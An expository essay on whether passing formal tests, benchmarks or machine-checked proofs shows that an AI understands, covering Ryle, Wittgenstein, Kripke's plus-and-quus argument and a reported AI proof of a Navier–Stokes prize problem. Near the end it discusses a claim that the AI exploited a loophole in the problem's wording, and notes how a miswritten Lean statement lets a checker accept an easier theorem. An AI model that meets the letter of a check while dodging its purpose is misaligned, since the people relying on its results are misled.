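# Whether Passing a Formal Test Shows That a Machine Understands

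## What is being tested, and what would count as understanding

Philosophers of mind and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether passing a formal test shows that a machine understands. The question comes up whenever a machine meets criteria that people set in advance, as when a chatbot scores well on a law exam or a program meets all its written requirements. The dispute is usually about whether this success shows that the machine grasps what it is doing, or cares about it, rather than about the success itself.

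Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who asks an AI model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. Suppose the model has scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis. That is some reason to trust it, but a model can reach 95% either by relying on superficial cues or by tracking how causes, symptoms and treatments are related. The doctor can't simply check how the model did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on which disease the patient has, and the doctor doesn't know that yet. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor has to ask what the model understands, whatever word the doctor uses for it. One could object that the doctor needs only reliability on new cases, but the doctor would still need some reason to expect that reliability, and a list of past successes doesn't provide one by itself.

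### The basic terms

A *specification* states explicitly which outputs count as correct for which inputs. For example, the tariff board in a car park might list a charge of two euros for up to an hour and five euros for up to three. A payment machine meets this specification if it charges those amounts, however it calculates them.

A *behavioural test* assesses only what a system does or says, not how it produces that behaviour. In a practical driving test, for example, the examiner watches how the candidate handles junctions and uses mirrors, but cannot observe the candidate's thoughts.

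A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A school spelling test is similar if every class gets the same forty words and one mark for each correct spelling. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that designers often intend the tasks in a benchmark to represent real-world use. In the same way, the forty words are meant to represent English spelling as a whole. Whether they do so fairly is a question of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

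A *large language model* (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. It predicts text by assigning probabilities to words in context. For example, a model of English should rate "salt and pepper" as more likely than "salt and computer" (Trott, *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, 2022).

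### A claim with two blanks and a verb

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, treat "Do LLMs understand language?" as a question of the form "Does system S understand target T?", where both S and T need to be specified. The system might be LLMs as a class, one version of a trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with a person who gives it hints. The target might be the meanings of words, or English syntax. The same applies to people, since a student may understand formal logic with pencil and paper but be lost without them. One model's failure on a test therefore proves little about LLMs in general, and a success that depended on a person's hints may belong to the model and the person together.

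The word "understand" still needs a definition. On an *ability-based account*, understanding something means being able to do the right range of things with it, such as solving problems about it, predicting it, or answering questions about how it would behave if circumstances changed. On a *model-based account*, it means having the right internal representation, whatever the test score. A representation here is something inside the system whose structure matches the target's, as the layout of a street map matches the streets.

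Some accounts also require that the ability or representation came about through the right kind of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. The therapist has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who feels that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on the history of contact, because nothing else differs. Other accounts require experience. In an example Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows how to use the word.

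### Two systems that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues compare the accounts with the help of two imaginary systems. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. The first, LOOK-UP, is a *look-up table*: a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output, so that the system works nothing out. Its list holds observed falls. The second, EQUATION, computes

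d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance in metres, t the time in seconds, and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. The formula leaves out air friction. On the same assessment LOOK-UP answers 83% of the inputs correctly and EQUATION 76%.

The University of Arizona hosts a table like LOOK-UP's, with data from a 1942 study in which people fell freely from heights of up to 31,400 feet. One column gives seconds and the other gives feet fallen. Chen and colleagues don't list LOOK-UP's entries, so the middle column below gives plausible ones for a skydiver whose speed levels off at about 54 metres per second because of air resistance. These figures come from a standard drag formula and stand in for measurements.

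| Time of fall | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 seconds | 19.2 m | 19.6 m |
| 2.5 seconds | no entry | 30.6 m |
| 5 seconds | 108.7 m | 122.5 m |
| 10 seconds | 341.5 m | 490.0 m |

For two seconds, EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres, about 2% too far. By ten seconds it overshoots by 43%, because the real skydiver has almost stopped speeding up. If the examiner tolerates an error of 5%, EQUATION is right at one and two seconds and wrong at five and ten, while LOOK-UP is right at all four. At two and a half seconds, when the skydiver has fallen 29.6 metres, EQUATION is within 5% but LOOK-UP returns nothing.

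The ranking therefore depends partly on which times the examiner picks. LOOK-UP would score 83 and EQUATION 76 if, of a hundred questions, 83 were about times in the table and 76 were about falls short enough for drag to matter little. If the examiner changed ten of those questions from two seconds to two and a half, LOOK-UP's score would drop to 73 and EQUATION's would stay at 76.

A model-based account favours EQUATION despite its lower score, because EQUATION has a part that corresponds to how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance) and LOOK-UP does not. An ability-based account favours LOOK-UP only if the ability in question is scoring well on this particular test. Most people who build benchmarks also want *generalisation*, which is success on cases that differ from those a system was built or trained on, such as a time of two and a half seconds.

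LOOK-UP's defenders could patch it with a rule for averaging neighbouring entries. With 42.1 metres as the entry for three seconds, the patched table returns 30.6 metres for two and a half, the same figure EQUATION computes. So one novel question may not reveal a table. A change of circumstances is harder to patch. Given the Moon's value of g, about 1.6, EQUATION returns 3.2 metres for a two-second fall, which is nearly exact because the Moon has almost no air. LOOK-UP still returns 19.2. The philosopher James Woodward holds that grasping a system consists in this ability to answer what would happen if things had been different.

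The added requirements are less decisive here. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it is connected to falling bodies as directly as anyone could ask, air friction included, but the connection is to particular falls and hardly to gravity in general. Chen and colleagues give EQUATION no history, so people who disagree about the two systems may be imagining different histories for it. Requiring experience doesn't readily settle whether either system understands.

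The representation and ability accounts each have a weakness that pushes people towards the other. Someone can have a representation without using it correctly. Few would say that a person who constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain. An ability always covers more cases than anyone has observed, and examining a system's internal workings is one way to justify extrapolating to the rest. Some philosophers therefore require both representation and ability. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn requires an internal model of the target and reliable prediction, and holds that systems built from many-layered neural networks often meet this standard.

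### What a score is to understanding

Chen and colleagues invent an advocate for each system. Dr Benchmark argues that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, while Dr Decode argues that EQUATION does. They agree on both systems' percentage scores and on what is inside each system. Running the assessment again would not settle the matter, because they disagree about how a score relates to understanding.

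Dr Benchmark thinks that performing well is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks it is only evidence of understanding. Scoring more goals than the other side is what it means to win a football match, so anyone who accepts the final score knows who won. A temperature of 39 °C, by contrast, is only evidence of an infection, because the patient may have heatstroke instead.

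If performance constitutes understanding, a machine that performs well enough understands, whatever is found inside it, and the only useful reply to a doubter is a wider range of tests. If performance is instead evidence of understanding, its weight depends on how often systems without understanding would also pass. Suppose nine in ten systems with understanding pass a test, and so do eight in ten without it. Someone who began with even odds that a system understands should move only to nine to eight after learning that it passed. John Searle's thought experiment about a man following a rulebook and Ned Block's about a machine running on stored answers are meant to show that, in principle, a system with no understanding could perform flawlessly.

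Test answers are still only evidence of understanding on an ability-based account, because an ability covers cases nobody has tried and any list of answers is a sample of it. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers mostly treat benchmarks this way already, drawing conclusions about general reasoning from a set of puzzles. Only someone who identified understanding with the score itself could skip this inference, and they would have to say that LOOK-UP understands better than EQUATION until the examiner changes ten questions.

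The bar exam shows how an inference that is sound for people may not hold for machines. A high mark is good evidence about a law graduate because, in people, it tends to come with legal knowledge, some experience, and the ability to handle an unfamiliar case. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could score within the top 10%. It had no experience of legal practice, and its score left open whether it could also handle unfamiliar cases.

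Disagreements like the one between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode also occur outside thought experiments. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa describes a model that Vafa's team trained on street directions in Manhattan. The model gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but when the team tried to assemble a map from its output, the map included nonexistent roads and leaps across Central Park. Vafa concludes that the model had no real conception of Manhattan. Someone who thinks understanding a street plan is just being able to find the way could accept all these findings and still say that the model understood Manhattan very well, except where it got the other 1% of routes wrong. The better reply is probably to ask how the model handles detours and closed streets, where a bad map should start to produce bad routes.

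Trott describes two attitudes that people hold before they see such results. On what Trott calls axiomatic rejection, a system trained only on text cannot understand language, so a pass discredits the test and every result is irrelevant. On the "duck test" view, whatever behaves like something that understands does understand, so each new pass must count as evidence of understanding, though it remains open how many passes are enough. Trott leans towards the second view, provided that the tests are varied and theories of understanding guide their design.

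*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that debates about AI understanding often stem less from empirical disagreement than from different assumptions about what understanding requires. Once each side states its criteria, however, most of the remaining questions can be checked, and the answer need not be yes or no. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises treating any significant difference between human and machine performance as proof that the machine lacks a capacity altogether, even though people themselves have such capacities to different degrees.

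### Understanding, caring and consciousness

People who ask whether a machine understands often end up asking whether it cares or is conscious, which are separate questions. When someone cares about something, it matters to them and so guides their actions even when no rule, reward or observer requires it. A swindler can fully understand a widow's loneliness without caring about her, and a father can care deeply about his daughter's illness without understanding it at all. A test of comprehension therefore does not measure whether a machine cares, however well it does on the test.

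Being conscious means having any experiences at all. The public debate turned to consciousness in 2022, when Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that its dialogue model LaMDA was sentient. Trott, writing that year, argues that a workable definition of language understanding cannot require sentience, and points out that hardly anyone objects to calling grammatical parsing a mechanical operation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between functional understanding and human-like, experiential understanding. It finds that current models have substantial functional understanding within bounded domains, but holds that they lack the body and stable internal state needed for the experiential kind.

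Some philosophers think that conscious imagining adds to understanding or produces a different kind of it. For example, a person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Consciousness matters to whether passing a test shows understanding only where an argument makes experience a condition of understanding the target or of caring about it. Few arguments do this for falling bodies. The case is stronger for grief and love, since it is hard to see how anyone could take up a grieving person's point of view without some experience of what grief is like.

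## Why a written rule does not settle its own application

Philosophers have argued since the 1890s that it is not enough for an examiner to establish that a machine has the right rule. Someone or something must still apply the rule, and no wording can guarantee how it will be applied. Examiners might hope to rely on a rule because an ability covers more cases than they can test. Anyone who has grasped the rule for addition, for example, seems to have the answer to every sum, including sums nobody has ever asked.

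### Why adding more rules does not help

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) concerns a single step in a proof by Euclid. In modern wording, the step goes from A and B to Z:

- (A) Two things that are equal to a third are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. But accepting A, B and C is still not the same as accepting Z, so Achilles needs D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He then needs E for the same reason. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook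 is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

Achilles keeps adding the rule for reaching the conclusion as another premise, which leaves the Tortoise no closer to Z. A computer file containing A, B and C likewise produces nothing until some procedure operates on it, and adding a fourth premise doesn't change that. Programs escape the regress because at some level a circuit carries out the step without reading another instruction about how to read instructions. So a machine may be able to state a rule of inference but not reason by it, or the reverse.

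In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) retells Carroll's puzzle with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise and extends it to intelligent behaviour in general. He argues against the doctrine that an action is intelligent because the agent first considered a rule for it. People can consider rules cleverly or stupidly, so by the same doctrine, considering a rule cleverly would require considering another rule first, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

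Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it or can't see how it applies. He would still get full marks on a written exam on the maxims. Researchers now look for a similar gap in LLMs between stating a concept and applying it, which they call potemkin understanding. Ryle also describes someone who can recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley. Ryle would say that this person no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. LOOK-UP, the stored list of falls, is much like this person.

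Ryle's regress arises only if knowing a rule means consulting it. Some later philosophers hold that grasping a rule can guide action without a separate act of consulting it, and the regress does not apply to their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* replies that Ryle was instead arguing about considering recipes and other instructions in order to guide what one does. An LLM doesn't ordinarily look up a rule of grammar before it writes a sentence, so the regress gives no reason to deny that it knows grammar.

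Ryle offers a reason for doubt elsewhere, when he distinguishes drill from training. Trainers drill a circus seal until it performs its tricks without thought. A soldier trained to read maps learns to judge his own performance, so he can recognise and correct his mistakes. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) Ryle added the example of a clock that keeps good time, and wrote that intelligence requires applying criteria as well as satisfying them. Most formal tests check only whether the outputs satisfy the criteria. But Ryle asks for further performance as evidence, such as spotting and correcting fallacies, and an examiner can test that too by giving the machine a flawed proof.

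### The pupil who was told to add two

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a teacher who trains a pupil to write the natural numbers, then other series, such as 0, 2, 4, 6 in response to the order "+2". The pupil passes tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. He seems to understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000".

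Everything the pupil wrote before 1000 was correct. The teacher can object that the pupil was meant to write the next number but one each time, but this only restates the rule, and the pupil may interpret the restatement in his own way too. The teacher also didn't think of every step, such as the one from 1000 to 1002, when he gave the order. Wittgenstein compares the pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Pointing again wouldn't help, because he would interpret the second gesture the same way.

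This leads to a paradox in section 201 of the book. If every action fits a rule under some interpretation, every action also conflicts with it under another, so the rule neither permits nor forbids anything. Wittgenstein blames the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it, that is, replacing one wording of it with another. People go by a signpost because they have been trained to and because there is a regular custom of using signposts. Wittgenstein expects people to say "This is simply what I do" when they run out of justifications for going on as they do.

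Acting in accord with a rule therefore differs from following it. A stone dropped down a well conforms to the formula for falling bodies without following it. Wittgenstein adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, since otherwise nobody could get a rule wrong. He also imagines two people who yell and stamp their feet in a sequence that some code would translate into a game of chess, and asks what right anyone would have to say they were playing a game. A machine that passes a formal test has shown that it acts in accord with the rule on the tested cases, as the pupil did.

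Wittgenstein asks whether a pupil who continues a series correctly to the hundredth place has understood it, and says that nobody can state how far the pupil must get. He also concludes that understanding is not any one inner process that accompanies the correct answers. Someone who watches the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 appear and exclaims that he can go on may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10, or simply recognised the series. The formula could also occur to a person who didn't understand it. For Wittgenstein, how people go on to apply the formula remains a criterion of whether they have understood it.

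Wittgenstein makes a related point about pupils trained to read aloud like machines. At first a pupil is right by accident, and later the trainer declares that the pupil can read. No word counts as the first the pupil really read unless the trainer lays down a rule, for example that it is the first in a run of fifty correct words. The pass mark on a benchmark is a similar decision, even when there are good practical reasons for it.

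### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the paradox into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail. Suppose that a person has never added numbers as large as 57, and now faces 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "+" this person has always meant a different function, *quus*:

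x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57; otherwise 5.

Since 68 is not below 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic questions which function the person meant, but doesn't dispute the person's memory or that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the table shows, all the person's past answers fit both plus and quus. The last column gives a variant of quus with the limit raised to 1,000.

| Question | Plus | Quus | Quus with a limit of 1,000 |
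|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 1,000 and 1 | 1,001 | 5 | 5 |

An examiner could ask all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 without seeing any difference between plus and quus. The question 68 + 57 would distinguish quus from plus, but it would not detect a variant that matches plus up to 1,000. A test that went past 1,000 would still not rule out variants with higher limits.

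The same construction defeats any finite test with numerical answers. Suppose a machine has to double 1, 2 and 3, and answers 2, 4 and 6. Doubling fits these answers, and so does

f(x) = 2x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any value of k, because the added part is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 4 the added part is 6k, so with k = 1 the function gives 14 instead of 8. For a test of a thousand questions the formula needs a thousand brackets, and infinitely many values of k still fit. Tennant (1998), in *indubitability (or "certainty")*, reads Kripke's example as a warning of this kind about a subject who has passed our tests of competence.

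An examiner usually assumes that there is a fact about which function a machine computes, and worries that the test might not reveal it. Kripke's sceptic goes further, arguing that even someone who knew everything about a speaker's past behaviour and mental life would find no fact that made plus the function the speaker meant. The examiner's worry remains even if the sceptic is wrong. Further questions can rule out rival functions only one at a time, so the value of a test depends on which rivals were likely beforehand.

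### What could make it addition

Kripke concedes that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but asks what fact makes it false. One answer is that the speaker is disposed to give sums, and that meaning plus is simply having this disposition. A speaker may be disposed to answer 125 even if nobody ever asks for 68 + 57, just as salt in a dry jar is disposed to dissolve in water.

Kripke raises three objections to the view that a speaker's dispositions fix what they mean by "plus". People die before they can add very long numbers, so their dispositions also fit a function that matches addition for shorter numbers and gives 5 for longer ones. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone might reliably answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, and on this view they are computing some other function correctly rather than adding badly. Kripke's main objection is that a disposition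 only concerns what a speaker will say, whereas meaning plus bears on what they ought to say.

Defenders of dispositional accounts appeal to ideal conditions. Salt keeps its disposition to dissolve even in water that is already saturated, and a person who makes mistakes and has a limited lifespan may likewise be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say, since they might go insane. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, Hannah Ginsborg (2011) doubts that ideal conditions can meet the main objection in any case. When salt fails to dissolve, nobody says it is failing to do what it should.

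If dispositions were enough to settle which rule is being followed, machines would easily count as following rules. Engineers can give a computer more memory, and a program that adds digit by digit will then handle longer numbers, so its behaviour under better conditions is easier to predict than that of a person with an enlarged brain. DeLancey's *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* summarises Kripke's reply that a machine is finite too, and that when it breaks, something has to settle that it has broken. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, applies this to computers. If a computer outputs 5 for a sum larger than any it has processed before, people will call it a malfunction, but 5 was correct if the computer was running a program for quaddition. Feser holds that no physical feature of the computer settles whether it malfunctioned while adding or computed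 quaddition correctly.

Appealing to the designer's intention does not settle how a machine should apply a rule, because what the designer meant is open to the same doubt. A repair shop would still use that intention to judge whether a calculator is working correctly. The appeal also suits LLMs badly, because nobody wrote the procedure by which an LLM adds. Its trainers set a standard when they mark answers right or wrong, but only for the answers they mark.

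Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. According to DeLancey, Kripke answered that simplicity depends on who is judging and doesn't justify anything. The philosopher David Lewis defended a stronger version of this reply. He held that some functions and properties are objectively more natural than others, which makes them better candidates for what a speaker means. Green, for instance, is more natural than "green until 2100 and blue afterwards". If Lewis is right, a machine whose answers fit both functions can mean plus for the same reason a person can.

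Simplicity is more useful as evidence. An examiner who has seen thousands of correct sums has good reason to expect another, but the rival rules in actual tests are often less bizarre than quus. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," the verb agrees with its subject, "keys". A rival rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet", which would give "is". The nearest-noun rule is arguably simpler, since it needs no grasp of sentence structure, and the two rules give the same result whenever the subject stands next to the verb. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text that fit both rules. The models still got the agreement right in new sentences where many words separated subject and verb. This is good evidence against the nearest-noun rule, although no evidence of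 this kind could exclude every rival.

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact. Members of a community may say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they may withdraw the claim if he starts answering 5. Whatever seems right to someone isolated from birth is right, so Kripke thinks the idea of a mistake does not apply to them. Of the replies, this comes closest to making a pass sufficient for understanding, because agreement in "enough cases" is a finite test. An LLM whose sums agreed with ours would seem to qualify for the same description as Jones, unless the description applies only to members of the community.

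Simon Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are as finite as one person's, and that whatever seems right to the community would be right for it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reject the sceptical argument as self-refuting, since it would deprive its own words of meaning. They also think that a practice requires regular action over time, but not more than one person. If regularity alone were enough, however, Ryle's clock would count as following a rule, so a machine would probably also need some way of treating its own outputs as right or wrong.

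Ginsborg builds an account around something like that. In her example, a child has learned to count by twos by copying what she hears, but hasn't learned to add. She says "40", then "42", and an adult asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". She can't cite a rule, and may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Yet she may insist that 42 comes next, or fits what she was doing. Ginsborg uses the term *primitive normativity* for the way the child takes her answer to be appropriate to what came before, without first recognising a rule that it follows. On this account, to mean plus is to be disposed to give sums while taking each answer to be appropriate in this way. The disposition therefore comes with the "ought" that salt lacks.

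Alexander Miller, in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, objects that this middle position may reduce to one of the two views it lies between, because the child's sense of fit either is just another disposition or already contains the meaning it was supposed to explain. The same difficulty arises with an LLM. If a model answers 42 and is asked whether it should have said 43, it can reply that 42 was right and explain why. It is hard to tell from the transcript whether the model takes 42 to be appropriate or has only produced a second correct output. Ginsborg's account allows that a machine could follow rules, but a list of correct sums would not show that it did.

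Some philosophers say instead that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that nothing about behaviour or the brain explains. Kripke thought this reply might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because it leaves it a mystery how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums. An examiner who accepts the reply also has nothing to look for in a machine or a pupil.

Kripke's argument began with people and applies to them as fully as to computers. No finite record of anyone's sums rules out quus, and if the wiring of a computer can't rule it out, it is hard to see how the wiring of a brain could. The argument alone therefore can't count against machines. Anyone who concludes from it that computers don't really add has to name something that people have and computers lack, such as a sense of what fits, membership of a community, or a basic fact of meaning, and support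 that claim separately.

### "Meaning is use" and language models

People who think that LLMs understand language often appeal to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. An LLM learns from an enormous record of how people use words, and it can use them appropriately to explain, joke, translate and write programs. Wittgenstein also advised readers not to think of understanding as a mental process. On this reading, someone who agrees that the model uses a word correctly but still asks whether it really understands the word is looking for the hidden process that Wittgenstein warned against.

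Their opponents cite the same book. In it, Wittgenstein describes following rules, giving orders and playing chess as customs, and says that people who share a language agree in a "form of life". He imagines an explorer meeting people whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions, and says there isn't enough regularity to call the sounds a language. He also asks why a dog can't simulate pain. Someone might teach it to howl on cue, but the surroundings that would make the howling a pretence are missing. An opponent can argue that the necessary surroundings are also missing when a model writes "I have a headache" or promises to be on time.

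The dispute is largely about how much the word "use" covers. If use means putting words in the right places among other words, LLMs are very good at it. Wittgenstein's example of a shopping slip marked "five red apples", which Kripke takes up, suggests a broader sense. The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. A model that only produces text cannot hand over apples, but a model that controls a shop's ordering system can send the right number to the right address, and its words then have consequences that people rely on. The objection from form of life is therefore stronger for some words than for others. It is weak for "five" and fairly strong for "headache", which Wittgenstein traces back to a child who hurts himself and cries, and whom adults then teach to speak instead.

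Millière and Buckner reject the common inference that a model can only predict words, and so cannot reason, because it was first trained to predict words. They call this the redescription fallacy. An account of how training shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. They also warn against inferring competence directly from good performance, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons. They recommend running controlled experiments with new material and studying the mechanisms inside the model.

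Some defenders of LLMs also appeal to the models' internal structure. The philosopher Céline Budding argued in 2025 that LLMs can have tacit knowledge, the kind native speakers have of grammar rules they can't explain. Budding uses criteria that Martin Davies set out in 1990, which require internal states that carry meaning, have structure, and play a systematic part in causing behaviour. Davies himself had denied that neural networks could meet them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the appeal to use, although people sometimes offer the two together. If internal structure matters, two models could use a word equally well even though only one of them understood it, so correct use would not be all there is to understanding.

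## Meeting a specification to the letter: proofs, programs and rules with a purpose

A finite list of correct sums can't distinguish addition from every rival function, but a proof can cover infinitely many sums at once. A machine-checked proof is therefore the strictest formal test a machine can pass. Mathematicians now often check proofs in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove software correct.

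### What a proof checker verifies

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines a whole number n as even if n = 2 × k for some whole number k. They then state the theorem that m + n is even whenever m and n are, and supply a proof. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and a + b is a whole number, as the definition requires. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms and theorems it has already accepted. The author may be a person or an AI model, and may have found the steps by insight or by trial and error.

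Suppose the author had typed "fraction" instead of "whole number" for k. Every whole number would then count as even, since 7, for example, is 2 × 3.5. The kernel would accept the same proof with fractions in place of whole numbers. The theorem would be true, but it would no longer be about even numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to make sure the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a wrongly written statement was more likely than a harmful bug in Lean. Another warned that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised.

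### The outside force in the Navier–Stokes proof

Wording mattered a great deal to a proof that OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, 88 hours after the first agents started work. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The problem concerns an equation for the flow of fluids such as water:

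∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side gives the forces on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth, without jumps or kinks, can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

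*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022) is the official wording of the problem. It dates from 2000 and requires a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeating boxes | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
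| C | Infinite | Any smooth force that fades away | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts |
| D | Repeating boxes | Any smooth force that fades with time | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts |

A and C could both have been true, because a force might cause a blowup that would never happen without one. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it within a limited region, and its speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1 while its total energy stays bounded.

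It is easy to satisfy the equation by inventing a flow that blows up and defining the outside force as whatever makes the equation balance. Keeping that force smooth is difficult, as a simpler case shows. Let an object's speed be v = 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. If only the outside force accelerates the object, so that dv/dt = f, then f has to be 1/(1 − t)². This also becomes infinite at t = 1, so the blowup comes from the force the solver chose. If the object's own motion also accelerates it, so that dv/dt = v² + f, the two growing terms cancel and f can be zero.

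OpenAI's proof uses a similar cancellation in a fluid. A vortex spirals inwards and speeds up while its core shrinks. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the core's top speed grows roughly a hundredfold and its energy falls to roughly a hundredth. In a ring around the core, the vortex alone would need an infinite force. The proof adds rapid pulses there, and their momentum cancels the infinite part of the force, leaving a smooth remainder. If the Lean version of C had left out the word "smooth", the kernel would have accepted a proof of a far easier theorem.

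OpenAI's published Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains formal versions of C and D, with instructions for checking them independently. Even Fefferman's wording of B and D, in which the fluid repeats in identical boxes, needed an erratum to add that the pressure must repeat too. Without that condition, a pressure that dropped steadily across all of space could accelerate the whole fluid to any speed with no outside force.

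But many specialists felt that C was the wrong question. Fefferman had offered four statements to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem, and most groups thought the heart was blowup without a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying that the Clay problem was settled but the most important one was not. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that its blowup disappears if the force is removed. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the forced approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, replied that every known fluid is under some force, so including one makes complete sense. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster solved the unforced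 problem in November, with heavy use of AI.

OpenAI had given statements A to D to separate groups of agents, so the agents that proved C did what people had asked. Howlett describes the model as having found and exploited a loophole in the question, but if anyone exploited a loophole, it was the company. The episode is poor evidence that the machine missed the point of the problem, and better evidence that experts can agree on every word of a specification and still disagree about its purpose.

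### Correct proofs that few people understand

Checking a proof used to require people to understand it, at least step by step, but with Lean it no longer does. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof of a related result by 22 August 2026, and Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version "the most horrendous I have ever read". Computational Complexity observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that explains it. Tao lists the November results in order of how "digested" they are, starting with one that already has a human-readable proof.

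In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston (1994) argued that the main question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct, and arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true. Similarly, beginners with a computer may print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't want a list of answers.

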